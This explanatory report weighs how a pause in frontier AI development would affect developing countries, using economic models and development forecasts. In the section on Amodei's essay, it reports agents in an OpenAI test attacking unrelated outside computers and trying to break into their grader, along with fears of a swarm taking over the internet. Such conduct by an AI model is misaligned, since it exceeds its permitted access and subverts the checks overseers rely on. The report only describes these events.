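# How a pause in AI development would affect the Global South and sustainable development

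## What a pause would stop, and who the Global South is

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to building AI systems above a certain level of ability. Its supporters want time for safety research and oversight to catch up with the technology. The Global South usually means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, where most of the world's people live. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the systems that a pause would halt. Yet many governments in the Global South count on AI for economic growth, health care and schooling, and for progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN members set in 2015 to meet by 2030. How much a pause would harm these countries depends first on which AI work it would stop.

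### Frontier development and diffusion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own, as "agents". To train such a model, a company uses specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data, often for months, while the program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. The chips and computing time are called compute, and few can afford enough of it. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. They count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States.

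Once training ends, the model is a finished file, and answering a question with it takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* (2026) explains that the leading American companies keep their models on their own servers and control access and prices, while Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt.

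Frontier development produces new AI capabilities, while diffusion is the spread of a finished technology into everyday use. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first existing anywhere and, for example, a nurse in rural Malawi being able to use it. This lag depends on prices, languages and a country's readiness, which includes its electricity, connectivity, devices, skills and working institutions. A pause would apply to frontier development, but most of what keeps AI out of rural clinics today are barriers to diffusion.

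### Five measures that people call a pause

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on a clinic or school that uses today's models |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | Making models stronger than a set level | None at first; no stronger model arrives while the halt lasts |
| Pacing | The rate at which capabilities grow | None at first; better models arrive more slowly |
| Cap on compute | Chips or computing time | None if the cap covers only training; dearer or rationed service if it covers all use |
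| Limits on release | Putting finished models on the market | None if an authority blocks a new model; loss of service if it withdraws one in use |
| Limits on access | Which people or countries may use a model | Immediate loss of service for those it excludes |

A halt to training leaves existing models running, but it could stop people from adapting them to languages that AI handles badly. Adapting a finished model to Hausa or Quechua is also training, on a very small scale, so a ban on all training would end this work. It could continue under a halt that applies only to training above a high threshold.

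Pacing has no agreed measure yet. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) list several candidates: capability thresholds, compute allocation, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. If companies chose the last measure and moved chips from research to running existing models, users of those models might even benefit.

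ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as the most representative case of pacing. Limits on compute could also affect ordinary users, because the same chips can train a model and run it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes from the outside. Inspectors who could count only chips would have to limit both activities, and companies short of chips would probably serve their best-paying customers first.

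Limits on release do not slow capabilities, because a company can keep developing models privately, so ChinaTalk does not count them as pacing. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed such limits in June 2026. Under its proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. The rules would apply only to developers that train with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

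Delaying the release of American models can also affect people who use free models that no American rule covers. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the American lead. It reasons that if US companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from. A school in Lagos that runs a downloaded Chinese model could keep using it, but might wait longer for the next one.

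The US government has already limited access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from Fable and Mythos, the company's most capable models at the time, after a report that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an opinion article whose author doubted that the ban would last. Users abroad lost the service without any training run having to stop. Of the five measures, only a limit on access would affect a clinic the same day.

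### The calls for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories said they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. No leading laboratory stopped. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks and that nobody had yet built. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Neither document called for switching off models already in use.

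In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the AI companies. Anthropic spoke in June of slowing or suspending development, and in late July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Also in July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

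Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the construction of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in a test at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task, including some at the software-sharing company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

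He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
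2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to The New Indian Express, the plan does include a full pause, as the highest of four levels of possible agreement with China. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement.

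Rivals backed the September essay within days. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) records support from Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Altman, who said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. None of the three named a rate of progress, as The New Indian Express noted. Critics saw self-interest, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that such rules would burden newcomers and protect large incumbents like Anthropic. The US and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown.

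Amodei describes AI's benefits for humanity as a whole. He believes it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth, and in November he listed poverty reduction among the gains. But his three steps sort countries by form of government, not by income, and they have a strategic aim. The Irish Times quotes him as writing that any global decision on pacing should be one that "protects the lead of the US and its allies". To protect that lead, he backs restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

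The New Indian Express argues that every measure for slowing China also slows anyone else behind the leaders, including India. This overstates the effect of chip controls, since Washington could exempt India from rules aimed at China. The objection is stronger for distillation, because a ban would slow any laboratory that learns from American models, whether Indian or Chinese. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) asks whether the rest of the world can have a say if two powers set the pace of AI development.

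### Groups within the Global South

"The rest of the world" is too coarse a term for working out who would lose. Cai and Guan sort the Global South by what countries can do with AI and by what they want from its rules, and arrive at four types:

- "development-first" countries, including most members of the African Union
- "rule-balancing" countries, such as the South-East Asian members of ASEAN
- "sovereignty-shaping" countries, among them India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia
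- "external-embedding" countries, such as the Pacific and Caribbean island states, which work mainly through existing regional and international bodies

They doubt these countries will soon act as one bloc, and instead expect loose cooperation on specific issues such as affordable compute, open models and data in local languages.

The typology helps predict how governments will negotiate. How a delay would harm or benefit a country depends more on how that country earns money from AI or hopes to use it.

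**Countries building their own models** are mostly the same countries as the sovereignty-shaping type. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has published its Falcon models since 2023. A halt that applied only at the frontier would give such countries time to catch up. Certification rules could instead keep them behind. The New Indian Express warns that requiring models to have a certificate for each new capability would freeze the ranking of companies on the day the requirement began. China also calls itself a developing country, but its companies work near the frontier, so a pause would restrict them directly.

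**Exporters of IT and office services**, such as India and the Philippines, sell work that AI models increasingly do. A pause in training new models may give a call-centre worker in Manila more years of employment, but clients abroad can keep replacing workers with existing models.

**Suppliers of minerals, energy or data-centre sites** earn from the physical expansion of AI. Chile and Zambia mine copper, and the Malaysian state of Johor hosts large data centres. A cap on compute would reduce demand for what they supply and ease the strain on local power and water. A delay in releasing finished models might barely affect these countries, since construction could continue.

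The **least developed countries** are the states on the UN's official list of the poorest and most vulnerable. In many of them, most people are offline. Someone without electricity or a phone signal cannot use today's models, so a pause on stronger ones would change little for that person directly. It could still delay indirect benefits, such as a better malaria vaccine developed with stronger AI, which could reach people who have never been online.

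The groups overlap. India builds models and exports services, but it also has villages in a position closer to a least developed country's than to Bangalore's.

### Later, never, or avoided

The effect of a pause on each group consists of what arrives later, what never arrives, and what harm is avoided, compared with what would happen without a pause.

A delay at the frontier need not mean an equal delay everywhere. Suppose a new capability would appear in 2027 and take three years to become cheap and fit for local use. It would be available in 2030 without a pause and in 2032 with a two-year pause. A district that already has power, phones and trained staff would get it two years later because of the pause. A district that will have them only in 2031 would get it one year later, and one that won't have them until 2035 would see no delay. This example assumes that a pause wouldn't change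 the other dates, but it might. Companies with no new model to sell might work harder at spreading the old ones, or investors might lose interest and put off building cables and power lines.

When a country gets a benefit late, some of its people may miss it entirely. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a treatment arrives two years late, people who die in the meantime never receive it, and a pupil who leaves school before a good tutoring program exists does not get those years back.

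Avoided harm is the hardest of the three to count, because it includes disasters that might not have happened even without a pause. An attack on the internet of the kind Amodei fears would also affect mobile-money users in Nairobi, who had no part in building the AI system behind it. But a pause would only delay such harm unless companies and governments used the time to make the next models safer.

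## What economic models say about who pays for delay

The example of the districts that would lose two years, one year or none to a pause follows a simple rule, which also holds for whole countries:

**arrival date = the later of (frontier date + diffusion lag) and (readiness date)**

A pause delays the frontier date by as long as the pause lasts. With a frontier date of 2028 and a lag of three years, a two-year pause moves arrival from 2031 to 2033. A country ready in 2029 therefore loses two years, while one that is not ready until 2033 loses none. On this arithmetic, most of the delay falls on the better-prepared parts of the Global South.

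The poorest economies may be decades away from readiness for AI. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that economies below a certain threshold of human capital (their people's education and skills) take about 65 years on average to leave the lowest level of productivity. Those above the threshold take about 25 years. These estimates cover productivity in general, not readiness for AI, but both are far longer than a two-year pause.

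These calculations change if a pause also moves the other dates. If investors delay building a power line by a year, the country that was going to be ready in 2033 loses a year after all. If companies use the pause to cut the lag from three years to two, the country ready in 2029 loses one year instead of two.

Readiness may also depend on AI itself. Imam and Temple argue that AI could help poor economies catch up if it lowers their costs of learning and of adapting new technology. In that case, a pause would also delay readiness, and the poorest countries would lose time that the formula leaves out. The readiness date also differs for each benefit. For example, a new vaccine requires refrigerators and nurses, but not smartphones.

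### Growth against the risk of extinction

Counting lost years leaves out the reason for having a pause, which is that advanced AI might kill a great many people. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, put growth and danger into one model. Each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of ending the human race. Being dead counts as zero. Society should then keep running the AI until

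**v(c) = g/δ**

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and consumption per person at around $40,000, so v is about 6.

He sets annual growth g at 10% and annual extinction risk δ at 1%, a figure he says he made up for illustration. Then g/δ is 10, and society should keep using the AI until people are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. How rich that is depends on how fast extra money loses its value to them. If wellbeing grows with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount, they should continue until they are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster (a curvature parameter γ of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4%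 risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is below the current v of 6, so Americans should want the AI switched off immediately.

Jones adds that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, someone who consumes a twentieth as much as the average American has a v of about 3. Under his formula, with an extinction risk of 2% a year, this person would want to run the AI for 20 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become seven times richer.

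### How much risk a poor person would accept

A single choice is easier to follow than a choice of how many years to continue. Let a person's wellbeing be u + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today, and let death count as zero. If AI goes well it multiplies consumption by A for good. If it goes badly the person dies. The gamble is worth taking as long as the risk of death is no higher than

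**ln A / (u + ln A)**

Take u = 6 for a rich person and u = 3 for someone who consumes a twentieth as much.

| Person | Consumption if AI goes well | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Rich (u = 6) | Doubles | 10.4% |
| Poor (u = 3) | Doubles | 18.8% |
| Poor (u = 3) | Rises by 41% | 10.4% |
| Poor (u = 3) | Rises by 10% | 3.1% |

If AI doubles everyone's consumption, a poor person has a stronger reason than a rich person to continue AI development. If it doubles the rich person's consumption but raises the poor person's by only 10%, the poor person has a much stronger reason to stop. The two agree when the rich person's consumption doubles and the poor person's rises by 41%. Poor people's interest in a pause therefore depends on how much of the growth would reach them, not only on how much they need it, and forecasts of how much would reach them differ widely.

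These limits apply to a choice between AI now and AI never, whereas a pause only delays AI. Suppose the risk today is 5%, the pause would last two years, and people discount the future by 4% a year. The rich person whose consumption would double should want the pause if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. The poor person whose consumption would double needs a reduction of about 1.2 points, because they lose more by waiting two years for the gain. The poor person who stands to gain 10% should want the pause even if it makes AI no safer, because a 5% risk is already too high for so small a gain.

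Health gains change these results more than income gains do. In a second model, Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate as well as speeding up growth. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, whereas extra years of life directly offset the risk of losing years to extinction. Jones calculated this for people who already expect to live to 100. Countries where many children die of malaria have more early deaths to prevent, if the treatments reach them.

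### When to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures outcomes mainly in years of life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would leave them about 1,400 years on average. On those numbers, launching superintelligence at once is better than never launching it unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

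He then asks how long to wait if safety research makes the launch less dangerous over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, p₀ the danger of launching today, and r the speed at which that danger shrinks. The best waiting time is

**t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]**

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a danger of 20% that shrinks by a fifth each year, the best wait is 3.2 years. Long waits make sense only when the danger starts very high and safety research is neither very fast nor hopeless.

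In a more detailed version of the model, safety research goes fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In that version, the best plan is often to develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing the system widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gave a similar reason for wanting to slow down in 2026 rather than in 2023.

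Bostrom concludes that people who are poor, old or sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, and that a policy which gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favor an earlier launch. He judges that people in rich countries have more years ahead of them on average, because the younger populations of poor countries don't make up for their shorter lives. His formula partly supports an earlier launch for poor countries, since the best wait falls from 3.2 years to 2.0 in a country where people have 30 years left instead of 40.

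That result still assumes that people in the poorer country would get the 1,400 years too. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he doesn't analyze this in his paper. For the Global South, how the benefits are shared matters more than anything else in the formula. If a successful launch raised those 30 remaining years only to 35, because the treatments stayed expensive or the clinics never received them, the best wait would be 10.7 years.

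Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could go wrong. A temporary halt might become a permanent ban, and people who expected to wait two years would never get the benefit. It might cause a recession. Or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends.

The exact numbers in such models deserve little trust. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to calculate the best length of a pause under various assumptions. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected results showed that some pause was best in cases where the original results had not.

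### Objections to these sums

One objection is that the models price lives by what people can pay. By Jones's method, a year of life is worth about $240,000 to the average American and about $6,000 to someone with a twentieth of the income. Those figures may describe how each of them would trade money against danger, but they don't show that one life matters 40 times as much as the other. A planner who added them up would protect the rich first.

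Jones's more cautious version has a worse problem, because it cannot describe very poor people. With γ at 2 and his American figures, anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, has a wellbeing below zero, which is the value the model gives to being dead. Jones puts living standards in the least developed nations at around a fiftieth of the American level, yet people there plainly do not prefer death. Estimating how much risk these people would accept requires either the logarithmic version, which is the most favourable to taking the risk, or a different model.

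Extinction may also be worse than the sum of the deaths. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, but acknowledges that many would find the risk of extinction worse. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. In an online discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that this is the correct standpoint, or the one he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

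The objection most relevant to poor countries is about who decides. Unlike a patient who consents to a risky operation, anyone who accepts a risk of extinction accepts it for everyone else too. The people with the most to gain are also the least cautious. By the formula above, an investor who lives like the average American and expects AI to make him a hundred times richer should accept a 43% risk of death. He would impose the same risk on a farmer in Niger who gains nothing. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, likewise found that selfish actors should take riskier gambles than would be right for humanity.

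The same objection applies to a pause. If the United States and China agreed to wait five years for safety, patients in poor countries who would otherwise have lived to see a cure would have had no say either. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom said that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. If he is right, a decision to hurry or to wait is unlikely to reflect what the poor would choose.

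### When AI makes poor countries poorer

In the models discussed so far, every country gains from AI if nobody dies. Economists have also described ways in which AI could work well and still leave some countries worse off. A pause might then help those countries, or only delay their losses.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, start from what poor countries sell. Many of them export goods that take a lot of cheap labour to make, and buy other goods with the proceeds. In their model, the world makes its output Y from capital K and labour L:

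**Y = K^α × L^(1−α)**

Here α is capital's share of income, and capital includes the skills of educated workers. A labour-saving technology raises α. World output rises but labour's share of it falls, and wages fall if the drop in labour's share more than offsets the rise in output. For a country with only labour to sell, the wage is also its terms of trade, the amount of imports its exports will buy.

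Suppose, for example, that α is 0.4 and the world has two units of capital per worker, with units chosen so that the new technology raises output only when there is more than one unit per worker. If the technology raises α to 0.5, world output rises by 7% but wages fall by 11%, so a textile exporter that owns no capital becomes 11% poorer.

Within one country, a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution exists to do this across borders. They find that countries that export natural resources, such as oil, face the same danger if AI lets producers use less of those resources.

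A two-year pause would keep the textile exporter's wages at their old level for two more years, but the loss would still come when the technology arrived. At a discount rate of 4% a year, delaying a permanent loss by two years reduces its present value by about 8%. The delay would help a 50-year-old seamstress somewhat but make little difference to her country.

The delay permanently helps a country only if the country changes in the meantime. In the example, a small step in the same direction hurts every country that owns less than about 46% of the world average of capital per worker and benefits every country above that. A country at 40% whose capital per worker grows 5% a year relative to the world average would cross that threshold in about three years, so a pause of that length could turn it from a loser into a winner. A country starting at 10% would need 31 years at the same rate. Korinek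 and Stiglitz say China may be among the winners because its economy has already changed enough.

Over time, higher returns lead people to accumulate more capital, which raises wages again. In models with only capital and labour, workers normally end up better off than before, so a pause would also delay their eventual gain. But if land or natural resources are scarce, their owners may take the gains, and wages can stay lower permanently.

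Korinek and Stiglitz also stress that societies can steer innovation towards tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them. A pause would not do this by itself, but if governments and companies used it for that purpose, they could avoid some of the loss.

### The IMF's "great divergence"

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, built a model for the IMF with one rich region, one poor region and three inputs: labour, ordinary capital and "robots", by which they mean AI and related technologies as well as machines. Output in each region is

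**Y = A × K^α × [ e^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) (bZ)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^((1−α)σ/(σ−1))**

A is the region's general efficiency, Z is the number of robots, b is how productive each robot is, and e sets the weight of labour. σ, the important term, measures how easily robots replace workers. At the start, output per person is 15 times higher in the rich region, because A is higher there. The AI revolution is modelled as a doubling of b in both regions.

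Three things then pull the regions apart:

- **Robots pay best where wages are high.** The gap in robots per worker equals the wage gap raised to the power σ. With σ at 3, wages ten times higher mean a thousand times as many robots per worker, so the rich region gains far more when robots improve.
- **Capital flows "uphill".** Savers in the poor region send their money to the rich one, where it now earns more. With σ at 3, output in the poor region falls for a time, and wages fall further and for longer than in the rich region.
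- **Export prices can fall.** In a version where robots replace only unskilled workers, the goods that the poor region specialises in become cheaper, and its output can fall permanently.

In the simplest version of the model, output in the poor region falls temporarily but eventually ends up higher than before, and its households also earn interest on what they lent to the rich region. Alonso and colleagues conclude that better robots leave both regions better off over the whole period. A pause would therefore leave the average household in the poor region worse off, because it would delay gains that outweigh the early losses.

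But unlike that household, a garment worker in Dhaka doesn't live forever or own assets abroad. She may lose wages in the bad years and have retired by the good ones, so a delay could benefit her. If the fall is permanent, as in the other version, the same arithmetic applies as for the textile exporter, and a delay mostly postpones the loss.

The poor country could also protect itself without a pause, by closing its borders to capital. In Alonso and colleagues' model, this largely eliminates the slump, but also nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption.

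A newer IMF model provides stronger support for delay. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) found that well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster immediately. Developing economies adopt later, and until they do, the higher cost of capital slows their growth. For example, if rich countries adopt a capability in 2028 and a poor country cannot do so until 2033, the poor country spends five years paying more for loans without having the technology. A two-year pause would move rich countries' adoption to 2030, while the poor country would still adopt in 2033, so it would face these higher loan costs without the technology for only three years.

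Here the pause removes part of the loss, as long as the country keeps preparing at the same speed. Che and colleagues also found that reforms that raise productivity and skills lead to earlier adoption and larger gains. A government can start these reforms with or without a pause, but they may not be enough to close the gap with advanced economies. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) expect low-income countries to keep gaining less than advanced economies even if they prepare better and have better access to data and technology.

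### The invisibility hypothesis

All these models assume that poor people remain part of the world economy, if on worse terms. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) suggests that many could drop out of it as advanced AI takes over decisions about credit, insurance, contracts and public programmes. Such systems need records they can check, so they favour "machine-legible" people, who have a stable identity, traceable payments and measurable output. A street trader who deals in cash has none of these, so lenders and insurers overlook her even though no machine has taken her job.

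The exclusion can then reinforce itself, because a trader who cannot get a loan makes fewer recorded transactions, which makes the next loan harder to get. Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best, expert knowledge becomes so cheap that it no longer matters where a person is born. In the worst, the leading economies no longer need the labour or the markets of the Global South. They find a middle outcome most plausible, in which today's inequality grows, well-connected elites in poor countries keep up with the rich world, and the poorest slowly become disconnected from both. Their paper presents an argument without a formal model or new data, so it does not estimate how many people this would affect or how soon.

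If they are right about the middle course, the poorest would lose very little from a pause. The street trader would gain no more from AI than the person in the table who gains 10%, and so would have almost no reason to accept any risk from it.

A delay might even do her lasting good, because exclusion can lead to further exclusion. If she has an identity card and two years of mobile payment records before the new systems arrive, she may get a first loan and stay visible to lenders, but if the systems come first, she may never build up that record. She would benefit in this way only if her government and bank used the time to register people like her. They would also have less time than the full pause, because a halt to frontier training would leave today's AI systems running, and Lechuga López and Lara see the same forces at work in those.

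## Forecasts of growth and jobs in developing countries

Economic theory can show which countries a delay would hurt, but not by how much, because that depends on what AI will add to their economies. The World Bank and the IMF both published estimates of this in the summer of 2026. Both estimates are based largely on existing AI tools, so they are a better guide to the losses from slow adoption than from a pause.

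### "A century in a decade"

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is the first comprehensive assessment of AI in low- and middle-income countries, where 6.8 billion people live. Its main claim is that AI could let these countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

This is an argument about expertise, although it sounds like a growth forecast. Poor countries have too few doctors, agronomists and trained officials, and producing more takes generations. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. If a nurse with an AI tool can screen a scan that used to need a specialist, her patients don't have to wait for the country to train one. The report's overview gives no calculation for the ten-to-one ratio.

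The growth figures in the same report are far more modest. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises the potential growth of developing economies (the rate they can sustain) from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. An economy growing at 4.9% a year grows as much in ten years as it would in twelve at 4.1%. To fit a century of growth at 4.1% into a decade, an economy would have to grow by 49% a year.

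### How the growth estimates work

The World Bank uses a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which in simplified form multiplies three numbers:

**productivity gain = share of output from tasks AI can help with × share of those tasks where people use it × saving per task**

If AI can help with tasks that make up 10% of a country's output, people use it for a third of those tasks, and it cuts their cost by 30%, productivity rises by 1%. In a poorer country where AI can help with only 5% of output and people use it for a tenth of that, the same 30% reduction raises productivity by 0.15%. Using this method, Acemoglu estimated a gain of 0.66% over ten years for the United States. Later studies with more generous assumptions estimated larger gains.

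The savings per task come from experiments, mostly with office workers. With an AI assistant, customer-service agents produced 15% more and programmers finished a task in 56% less time. The World Bank gives a range of 6% to 88%, but the top figure comes from a survey in which programmers judged their own productivity. Some of the experiments are also old by AI's standards, including one on writing that tested ChatGPT 3.5.

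The method, applied to 52 countries, yields productivity gains more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. Lower adoption in developing economies explains about two-thirds of the difference. In the most optimistic scenario, potential growth rises from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but by only 0.8 percentage points in developing ones. Developing economies would then grow 1.3 points faster than advanced ones, compared with 2.9 points faster without AI. Both groups would be richer than without AI, but developing economies would catch up more slowly. These rates describe total output, and poorer countries' populations tend to grow faster, so the gap in income per person would close even more slowly.

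The estimates assume today's rates of adoption and draw on experiments with past tools, so a pause in frontier AI development would reduce the projected gains only slightly. They also leave out benefits that only stronger models could bring, such as new medicines or agents that run a whole business process, so they can't be used to measure the loss of those benefits in a pause. The World Bank itself urges caution about the growth figures.

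### Jobs at risk and jobs improved

According to the World Bank's press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries more productive, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. In a developing country with 10 million workers, AI could automate 450,000 jobs and make about 1.6 million others more productive.

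These numbers come from an index of "exposure", which measures how many of a job's tasks AI could do or help with. Researchers score the tasks in each occupation and combine the scores with data on how many people work in it. The World Bank treats jobs with high exposure as candidates for automation and those with medium exposure as candidates for help from AI. The 16.2% is therefore the share of jobs that AI could help with, and nobody measured a productivity gain in them. The 4.5% is the share that AI could automate, with no date given, and is not a forecast of unemployment.

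The shares also depend on the cut-off researchers use to classify an occupation as exposed. The World Bank's cut-off counts about a quarter of all occupations as exposed. A cut-off at the median occupation would give noticeably higher shares, similar to those in earlier work that used the median.

Industries with few jobs can contribute substantially to a country's growth. In Kenya, the services most exposed to AI, including finance and information technology, contributed 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. If AI made these careers unavailable, Kenyan graduates would lose one of their few routes into the middle class, though most Kenyan workers would notice no change.

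A pause could benefit jobs, though not growth. It would not protect the 4.5%, since today's models can already do much of that work, but it would delay AI taking on further tasks, whether the effects are harmful or helpful.

### Why exposure measures can mislead

Many measures of exposure to AI take their lists of tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what American workers do. These lists can overstate exposure in developing countries. A bookkeeper in Ohio works in accounting software all day, while one in Kampala may spend much of the day on paper receipts and trips to the tax office, which AI can't take over. The lists understate exposure for a rural nurse who does work that an American hospital would leave to a doctor, because she could use help with diagnosis that an American nurse doesn't need.

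The World Bank's own job figures use an index by the International Labour Organization and the Polish institute NASK, which starts from Polish descriptions of occupations instead of the American database. Poland is also a high-income country, so much of the problem remains. The index ranks occupations much as the American-based measures do, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.85, but this agreement cannot show that either kind of description fits jobs in Malawi.

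Measures of exposure also leave out wages. Machines that cut and sew clothes automatically have existed for decades, but factories in Bangladesh and Cambodia seldom use them because their workers cost less. Low wages protect workers less when their client is abroad. An American bank deciding whether to replace its call centre in Manila compares the price of the software with what it pays the contractor, and the bank already has the electricity, data and engineers it needs to use the software.

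The most serious gap in the index is that it omits work nobody does yet. A smallholder who has never met an agronomist has no task called "consult an expert", so the index rates her job as barely exposed to AI. Yet advice for farmers like her is one of the main benefits the World Bank expects from AI. The index may therefore underestimate the share of jobs that AI could improve in the countries that most lack expertise.

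### Small AI and the large models behind it

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said in a press release that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers to reap" AI's benefits. He recommends small AI, which the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems.

Some of these tools are small. A model with up to 10 billion parameters can fit on a phone or laptop and needs no internet connection, while one with more than 100 billion usually needs a data centre. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf, runs offline on a phone. But two of the five examples that the World Bank lists run on large models in data centres, and are small only in the sense that users need no more than a basic phone. These are Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils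 reach by text message, and Ask Viamo Anything, which answers questions over an ordinary voice call.

Small models are often derived from large ones too. PROMPTS, which answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, uses a Swahili model adapted from Llama, an open model by the American company Meta. In 2022 the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024 the smallest such model had 3.8 billion and could fit on a phone.

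Kenya doesn't need to build a frontier model, as Gill says, but it has benefited from models built by others, and a pause would interrupt that supply. If the pause exempted small training runs, engineers could keep adapting existing models, but they would have no new, stronger models to shrink into smaller ones.

### Better AI or more users

In his foreword to the World Bank's report, Gill also tells developing countries to let richer ones worry about whether AI could wipe out humanity. The World Bank argues in the overview that developing countries' future depends less on how capable AI becomes than on how widely and well people use it, and supports this with scenarios for 2035.

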